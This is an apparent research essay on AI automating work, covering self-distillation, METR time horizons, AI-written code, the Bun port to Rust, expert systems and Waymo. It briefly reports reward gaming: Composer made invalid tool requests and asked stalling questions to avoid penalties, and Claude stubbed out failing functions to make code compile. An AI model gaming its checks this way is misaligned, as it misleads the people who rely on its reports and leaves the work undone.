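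In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 7B model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. But the original model got 91% when given the right article in its context. For facts like these, updating the weights was no better than looking them up, as long as the model could find the right page.

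### From single lessons to experience on the job

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) combined notes with weight updates. Models played two text-based puzzle games without being told the rules and wrote down what they learned. More notes helped at first, but progress levelled off as the notes filled the context. After self-distillation moved the lessons into the weights, the models did better than they had with the notes, and could start another round from the updated weights. However, each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games, while most people could probably work out the rules in a handful.

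Learning from one person may take much less data. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the user's next message as extra information. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a 4B model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. This is the best evidence against the idea that online learning always needs millions of users. But writing style is much easier to learn than a company's accounting practices, and another language model both simulated the user and judged the answers.

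Self-distillation can also make models worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied it to five models that reason at length before answering, using full mathematics solutions as the teacher's extra information. Each model's average score fell, with the smallest model dropping from 37.2% to 30.8%. A teacher that already has the solution has little need to reconsider its steps, and the trained models did less checking and backtracking. The same small model improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that wasn't given the solution.

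The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long attempts, which is worrying for work where an agent must notice its own mistakes. But Shenfeld and colleagues raised another reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, so the problem isn't universal. Feedback doesn't always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model scored 26.3% when given the results of running its code and 30.4% without them, though the scores varied widely across three runs.

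Another weakness Patel mentions is that if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from it, so the teacher's judgments about the later steps are of little use. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the first error onwards.

### Practising in simulations the model writes

Patel also proposes a more speculative method that he calls dreaming. After seeing how a company works, a model would write its own RL environments, rehearse the company's tasks in them and update its weights. A user might start this with a command at the end of a session, similar to the command that now makes a coding agent summarize its context.

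His precedent is EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games. He says that after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had also played for two hours. It played dozens of simulated games internally for each real move, so it needed little real experience but a lot of computing.

An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Suppose a manager rejects two taxi receipts without explaining why. The model could generate a thousand expense claims to practice on, but it would first have to guess the manager's rule, and if it guessed wrong, practice would make it better at following the wrong rule.

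The computing could also be expensive. Mechanize's founders estimated $480 per task for one training run, and at that rate rehearsing 100 demanding tasks would cost $48,000. A large company could spread this cost over many copies of the model, but a small one might find it cheaper to have an employee explain the rule.

### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader argument for learning from experience in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Silver led RL research at DeepMind, and Sutton wrote the essay that introduced the "bitter lesson", according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras, as summarized in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* The Go program AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, GPT-3 began the era of human data, and Google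 DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof began the era of experience in 2024.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over long streams of activity instead of short sessions. Rewards would come from the consequences of an agent's actions rather than from people judging in advance which actions are good. This view of rewards is a criticism of the rubrics that environment suppliers sell.

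AlphaProof is an odd example to use against purchased environments, because it learned from a formal proof checker, which can check any number of attempts at the same problem. That makes mathematics almost an ideal RL environment. AlphaProof shows that a system can learn a great deal from its own attempts, but not that it can learn from working in a company, where it can't retry the same month. Mechanize's founders cite the same bitter lesson to argue for building more environments.

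### Two stages of one route

Learning on the job is also the last step of Mechanize's plan. In their 2025 essay, the founders argued that RL was the most plausible way to give models this ability, but that it would require many more and much better environments than were then available.

Patel describes a similar sequence for the end of 2027. Practice in environments produces an agent that can handle an unfamiliar project without getting stuck at the first obstacle. The agent works with a customer for a week, and the customer rates the result thumbs up or thumbs down. If the week went well, the developer distils what the agent learned into the shared model. The model then gets better at work similar to what it can already do, which lets it take on slightly less familiar jobs.

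If agents can learn on the job, suppliers only have to make an agent competent enough to start work without costing the employer more than it is worth. Purchased environments could then contribute to broad job automation even though most of the learning would happen after deployment.

Composer has already gone through both stages on a small scale, training first in simulation and then learning from users. The self-distillation experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues also offer some indirect support. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary training with a 3B model but beat it by four points at 7B and seven at 14B, apparently because larger models make better use of what is in their context. If varied environments also improve in-context learning, they should make models better at teaching themselves, though the experiments varied model size rather than the number of environments.

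### Forgetting, confidentiality and unclear feedback

Updating a model for one job can make it worse at another. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in sequence, ordinary training damaged each skill once the next one began. Self-distillation preserved all three, although the researchers still report some loss of earlier abilities. A worker learns far more than three skills in a year. Cursor tests every new version of Composer for lost abilities before releasing it. A laboratory with a separate model for each of 10,000 customers would have to test every one of them after each round of updates.

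Training a separate model for each customer would help with confidentiality. If a law firm's corrections go into a shared model, another firm might be able to extract the first firm's client secrets. This risk is plausible, since OpenAI's audit found that coding models could recite parts of benchmark tasks. But a separate model could learn from only one customer's experience. Notes are easier to control, because a firm can delete them when its contract ends, while removing a single lesson from a model's weights is much harder.

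Methods that leave the customer's software alone may still need the customer's conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents from users' corrections. The agents run on people's own devices and connect to a training server. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from users requires transparency, consent and proper governance.

Users' reactions can also be hard to interpret. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes such feedback as sparse and noisy, and uses purchases as a clearer signal. Most office work has no equivalent of a purchase. A weekly thumbs up or down provides at most 52 bits a year, so methods that learn from written corrections are attractive.

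Models can exploit feedback from real users as well as from simulations. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues think real users make such tricks easier to catch, because they notice when work doesn't get done. Real users are less helpful for catching an accounting error that surfaces a year later.

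A user may also reward the wrong behavior on purpose, for example by praising an agent for approving expenses that company policy forbids. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

### Evidence that would favor each route

An employer could compare learning on the job with training in purchased environments by giving four versions of one model the same work for six months. Two versions would have trained in a few environments and two in many. In each pair, one version would keep written notes on the job, and the other would keep notes and also update its weights. Staff would count how many corrections each version needed per week on new work.

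| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Versions trained in many environments need few corrections from the start, and updating weights adds little | Pre-built training |
| Versions that update their weights keep improving after the others level off, however many environments they trained in | Learning on the job |
| Updating weights helps much more after training in many environments | Two stages of one route |

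Cursor could run part of this test now by giving a company with 50 programmers two versions of Composer, one fixed and one updated only on that company's work. If the updated version did clearly better at that work within a few weeks, without getting worse at other programming, one workplace would have supplied enough experience to improve a model. Otherwise, the fixed version with good notes would be more useful to the company for now.

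## Software engineering as the test case

Of all jobs, software engineering has had the best chance of being automated through training in purchased environments. AI labs have bought coding environments for longer than almost any other kind, code is unusually easy to copy and grade, and programmers were among the first workers to use AI every day. If this training can automate jobs, software engineering should be among the first.

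Companies may not ship more software as models improve, and those that do may not need fewer engineers, so each effect needs separate evidence.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. To find the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which in simplified form is

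chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half. The average hides uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once RL uses a large share of computing. If so, growth has been faster recently partly because developers shifted their computing towards RL, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

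By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's next measurements. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

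The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Some doublings are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

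A long horizon is also weak evidence that a model can do an experienced engineer's daily work. METR compares models with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and gives both clear instructions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Staff may have been giving newer models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, but his evidence comes from jobs people needed done.

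### How much of the code AI writes

For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated functions in more than 30 million changes to code on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

Some companies use AI far more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that another engineer normally reviews before merging it into the main version. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early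 2025.

The number of pull requests developers wrote themselves fell to about a fifth of its previous level (0.1 × 2.09 = 0.21). AI replaced roughly four-fifths of what they used to write and added slightly more than their entire former output. If developers had written as much as before and AI had supplied the other 90%, output would have risen tenfold. Developers still had to decide what to ask the AI for and check the results.

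Anthropic has also used its own models to speed up its work. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Staff said they used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave this little weight, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

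### Translating Bun

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, shows what models can do under very favorable conditions. Bun's developers wrote it mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

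Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the result, and another applied the corrections. Sorting out the dependencies between the parts then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies fixed these and then the failing tests, until the whole suite passed on every platform.

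Bun's tests contain more than a million checks. Because the team had written them in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version too. The project closely resembled replication training but was easier because Claude could read the original source code.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner guesses that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. At the $120 an hour that Ord uses for an engineer, their 6,000 hours would cost $720,000, more than four times as much as the computing. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time.

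Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Independent evidence supports his claim that the Rust version is in use. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a Bun version number newer than the latest official release.

The tests still missed some bugs, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning features that had worked before and then broke. One came from a line of code that Zig runs in every version of the program but Rust leaves out of the version released to users, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but failed for some users.

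Claude also needed supervision. When asked to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change its instructions. Sumner had already decided that the port was worth doing and that it should copy the old design closely. Claude did about three years' worth of programming, but the person who knew the program best directed the work.

### From code to finished software

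In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far such gains reach. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for adopters of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside the developer, and of agents that work alone.

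| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort of reviewing and releasing it. For a single stage that gives code and human effort equal weight, a simplifying assumption, the formula is

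output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. On this estimate, buying more environments that teach models to write code faster would add almost nothing to finished software. Environments that taught models to write code that needs less review, or to take over the later stages, could add much more.

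App releases rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be saving money without producing anything for an app store.

He and colleagues had internal data from one company, but even there the size of the gain is uncertain. The raw doubling in output partly reflects changes that affected everyone, such as new priorities. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers think these methods miss benefits that build up with use. In a separate comparison, adopting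 AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by an uncertain 12% in older ones. The researchers call their results an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

Review was the bottleneck there too. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Engineers didn't later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring about obvious mistakes but doesn't show whether the code will be easy to change in three years.

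These data run only to the spring of 2026. Newer models may write code that needs less review.

### What tests leave out

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to add to a project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions.

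METR adjusted the models' results for this inconsistency. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, for example, METR counted that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After the adjustment, the share that maintainers would merge was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. OpenAI's audits found that many of this benchmark's tests reject good work, but METR found that the tests are also too lenient, since maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed.

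Some rejected solutions broke other code or failed to solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many solutions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. One would expect this pattern from training that rewards passing tests, though METR's study can't establish the cause. The next Anthropic model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly in code quality, so developers can work on this weakness.

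The models had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR stresses that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested is more than a year old.

In their 2025 essay, Mechanize's founders name several parts of engineering that are hard to grade. A customer may not know exactly what they want. A design may work today but make every later change harder, or commit the project to a choice that is hard to reverse. A builder could test for such design problems by having the model make ten further changes to its own program and scoring the last one, but each attempt would take much longer and cost more.

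Working with others is another gap. Early in the Bun port, copies of Claude that shared a folder kept running commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, until Sumner banned the commands. Developers could simulate this kind of conflict fairly easily by putting several agents in one project. Persuading another team to delay its release is harder to simulate, because the result depends on what that team wants.

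### Whether companies will need fewer engineers

Mechanize's founders expect software engineering to be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates. They predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without eliminating most engineering jobs, just as compilers write nearly all machine code. In 2000, a web developer had to build an endlessly scrolling page by hand. By 2025 this took only a few lines of code, yet the number of software engineers had grown. The founders expect engineers to spend more time planning features, testing, and coordinating between teams, until AI can do those things too.

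The prediction that software engineering will be the last job automated depends heavily on how they define full automation. They count the job as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise, and they think this requires AI that can take on nearly every responsibility a person could have at a computer. Almost any profession would be late to disappear by that standard, since accounting, for example, would survive as long as some company needed one person who understood accounts.

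In June 2026, Patel also said he would be willing to bet that overall demand for human software engineers would be higher by 2028, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. He didn't say whether by "demand" he meant jobs, pay or both.

If he meant jobs, the bet depends on two quantities:

engineers needed = software that customers want / software each engineer produces

If each engineer produces 46% more, as in the main estimate from He et al., employers can make the same amount of software with 32% fewer engineers. Demand for software has to rise by 46% to keep all the current engineers busy.

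Cheaper software creates some new demand. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year porting Bun by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so Claude didn't replace three engineers who would otherwise have been hired. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about half (3.1 / 2.09 = 1.48). Some of the additional developers were probably managers who had gone back to writing code, and the company may have been expanding anyway.

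Employers' policies are also evidence for the opposite view. He et al. cite a report that Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people.

National job counts alone won't settle the question, because hiring also depends on interest rates and how well technology companies are doing. A better test would compare hiring at companies that use AI heavily with hiring at similar companies that don't. If the heavy AI users needed fewer engineers each year while shipping as much software, Patel's bet would look weak even before 2028.

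### How far accounting and law resemble software

Models were trained on an enormous amount of public code before any RL, whereas accounting has no comparable public collection of company ledgers. Part of the progress in coding therefore did not come from environments. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in June 2022, before labs were buying environments on today's scale. Demirer and colleagues attribute about 40 percentage points of the 180% rise in commits to autocomplete and the rest to agents. Those agents appeared as labs did more RL, but also as models got larger and harnesses improved.

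The company data can't separate these causes. When He and colleagues tested their method by treating August 2025 as a release month, though no model came out then, the invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Software engineering is good evidence that text training, RL and heavy use together can change a profession, but much weaker evidence about what the environments contributed.

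Other professions have some of software's advantages:

| | Software | Accounting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | Vast, with histories of repairs | Few real ledgers | Many rulings, but little private advice |
| Automatic checks | Existing tests | Totals and matching records | Citations and required clauses |
| Hard to grade | Ease of later changes | Treatment of disputed items | Whether an argument will persuade |
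| Final human step | Review and release | Approval and audit | A lawyer's responsibility to the client |

For these reasons, a laboratory that spent as much on accounting environments as it has on coding environments would probably get less for its money. Coding skill makes up some of the difference, because agents already do many office tasks by writing code. For example, an accounting agent that can already write a program to match 10,000 payments to invoices doesn't have to learn how from accounting environments.

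The effect on employment could still be larger in accounting. An engineer's commit is several steps from a product people use, while a correctly processed invoice is close to the finished work. If a model handled invoices reliably, more of the gain might reach the employer than in software, where releases rose 30% after a 17-fold rise in lines of code. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

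Review is likely to limit output more in law than in software. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its extra code by letting AI do much of the checking. A law firm whose partners are personally responsible for its advice can't do that as freely. If AI triples the number of draft contracts and the partners still have to read every one, their time will limit how many the firm can finish.

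## Expert systems and self-driving cars as precedents

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to automate expert work by writing down what experts know. Starting in 2009, Google tried to automate driving with enormous amounts of practice, much of it simulated. Both efforts produced working systems, which spread much more slowly than their builders expected. People who doubt that purchased environments will automate most jobs can cite either effort, but the two differ from the present one in different ways.

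### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

An expert system was a program that stored a specialist's knowledge, usually as if–then rules. To build one, an engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote rules, ran them on old cases and went back to ask why the answers were wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, argued in 1977 that getting knowledge out of people and into programs was the bottleneck in applied AI. Experts had little time to spare and often couldn't explain how they reached a decision.

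High scores on professional tasks were already weak evidence of job automation in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built that decade, used roughly 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists judged 65% of its recommendations for ten meningitis cases acceptable. Five Stanford specialists who treated the same cases on paper scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. Yet hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions because the program had no connection to patients' records.

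XCON was a commercial success. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation ordered computers as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how to assemble it. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version, which Digital began using in 1980 with about 750 rules. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers expected roughly half to change each year as new products came out, or about 12 every working day. Even so, Digital estimated in 1989 that its configuration systems brought a net return of more than $40 million a year.

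So heavy upkeep didn't make XCON uneconomic, and it probably wouldn't make environments uneconomic either. In the earlier break-even case, replacing half of the 5,000 tasks each year would cost $11 million, or 0.18% of the occupation's wages. XCON was limited by its narrow coverage, since its rules were no help with another company's computers or with other kinds of work, such as Digital's accounts.

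Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to escape the bottleneck. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense. He planned for his team to enter it by hand until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986, he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995, his team had entered about a million statements. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million, and the work had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat's company found paying customers, but its staff were still entering knowledge long after he had expected Cyc to be learning by reading instead. Meanwhile, language models learned a good deal of common sense from ordinary text.

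Cyc is a worrying precedent for the last step of Mechanize's plan. Lenat also expected a broad enough foundation to produce a system that could learn the rest by itself. He couldn't tell how close he was from the growing number of entries, and Mechanize wouldn't be able to tell from the number of environments.

### Writing a test instead of a method

Environments still need expert labor for each field. Robotics developers, who also train with RL, need experts to design environments for every new task, according to a research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. Office environments already use far more of this labor than Cyc did. A supplier quoted in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* claims that its network provided 2.5 million expert hours in one quarter. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 1,250 working years, roughly what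 Cyc took in three decades. The supplier has an interest in overstating this figure, but even a tenth of it would exceed the labor that went into Cyc in its first decade.

Experts do a different job in building RL environments, however. MYCIN's builders had to write down how to choose an antibiotic, whereas in RL someone has to define success and the model learns how to achieve it.

If a developer wanted to automate XCON's work with an environment, the builder would write a program to check that the parts fit in the cabinet, have enough power and work together. The model would learn by trial and error which parts to choose. When Digital released a new disk drive, the builder would update the catalog and the checker, but wouldn't have to revise hundreds of rules for choosing parts. This avoids much of Feigenbaum's problem, because experts who can't explain their reasoning can often still recognize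 a good answer.

Reinforcement learning has less of an advantage over expert systems when a program can't check the result. Grading a legal brief, for example, takes a rubric, which is itself a list of rules that an expert has to put into words. The expert-system precedent therefore applies most strongly to work that depends on judgment, where environments also have the least reliable graders.

Language models also start with general knowledge, while MYCIN contained only its rules. A supplier of accounting tasks doesn't have to teach a model what an invoice is. This should make each field cheaper to add than it was in the 1980s, although nobody has published figures on how much cheaper.

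### Driving and rare events

Self-driving cars are a closer precedent because their developers used machine learning and simulation, as AI laboratories do. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have access to the cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

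One reason for the delay was the long tail, the very large number of situations that are individually rare but collectively common. If there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and a car meets each one once every 10 million miles, it will meet an unusual situation every 1,000 miles on average. Teaching the car to handle the 100 most obvious kinds would cover only 1% of these encounters. The same arithmetic applies to office jobs, which also have rare cases.

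Simulation helps with situations that engineers already know about. They can take a recorded near miss, change another car's speed or add a pedestrian, and run the scene thousands of times. By 2021, Waymo had reported more than 20 billion simulated miles and about 20 million miles on public roads. Driving is much easier to replay than most work with other people, yet Waymo still needed years on real roads to learn which situations to simulate.

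Patel uses driving to show how much more practice machines need than people. He says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even if all 16 years of her life count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles take about 11 million hours, only about 116 times as many. Its 20 billion simulated miles raise the ratio to about 8,600, so Patel's estimate holds for Waymo only if simulated miles count. Because simulated miles cost much less than road miles, the difference in data overstates the difference in cost.

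### RAND's calculation

Even a car that drives well has to be shown to be safe, and this takes far more driving than most people would guess. In *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how much. They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate r, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its rate is lower, the fleet needs enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

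n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because it requires enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. When RAND published the report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone was not a practical way to demonstrate safety.

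Waymo has now almost reached the smaller number, but it did so while carrying passengers rather than in testing beforehand. Its public figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether it would pass RAND's test. They are much more informative about injuries, which are common enough to compare after far fewer miles.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its reported total through March was just over 220 million, so nearly a fifth of the miles came in the last three months. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

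| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |

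Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of about 58. These are the company's own calculations, but it uses crash reports that regulators require, releases the data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

The human rate for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% of such crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk or tired, so an alert, sober driver would compare better with Waymo. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

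Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, which suggests that what its software learned in one city carried over to the next. Expansion has also become quicker, with later cities taking months after the first took 11 years. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove the specialists from behind the wheel in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that by September 2 it was opening service to the public in all three, bringing its total to 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas in October.

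This is encouraging evidence that what a model learns in reinforcement learning environments can transfer between similar settings. But driving in Tampa is much more like driving in Phoenix than insurance work is like bookkeeping, so expanding to a new city is better compared to a model learning accounting at one company and then doing it at another.

Commercial growth has been fast but less smooth. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested it could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026, it was providing just over 400,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided a record 1.53 million rides in California in September, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

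### The help that people still give

Waymo's cars ask remote workers for advice when they are unsure how to proceed. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the cars average 25 miles an hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving a week. Keeping 70 workers on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 hours of work a week, or 7% of the driving time. Waymo has therefore replaced most of the labor of driving, not counting cleaning, charging and repairs, though its cars still need people.

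Those figures don't show how often the cars need advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose this. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A human helper is therefore an imperfect safeguard, as a hurried reviewer would be in an office.

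Many unusual situations can also occur at the same time. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests for help from cars overwhelmed the remote team, and some cars stopped at intersections, as Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. An employer that keeps a few accountants to handle exceptions could have the same problem after a sudden change in tax law.

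Waymo is still finding situations its software handles badly. It updated the software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, but most of the violations under investigation happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026.

In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. Waymo also issued two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026)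 reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

All 4,488 Waymo vehicles needed the recall because they share software, so a flaw affects the whole fleet rather than one car, as a human driver's bad habit would. A working correction can also be applied to every vehicle, without retraining drivers one by one. If thousands of companies used the same AI accountant, a flaw in it would likewise affect all of them, and a working correction would fix it for all of them.

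### An error on the road and an error at a desk

Office automation should be able to start at much lower reliability than self-driving cars. By Waymo's benchmark, a human driver has an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is more than 10,000 hours of driving, or five working years. Few office workers go that long without a significant mistake.

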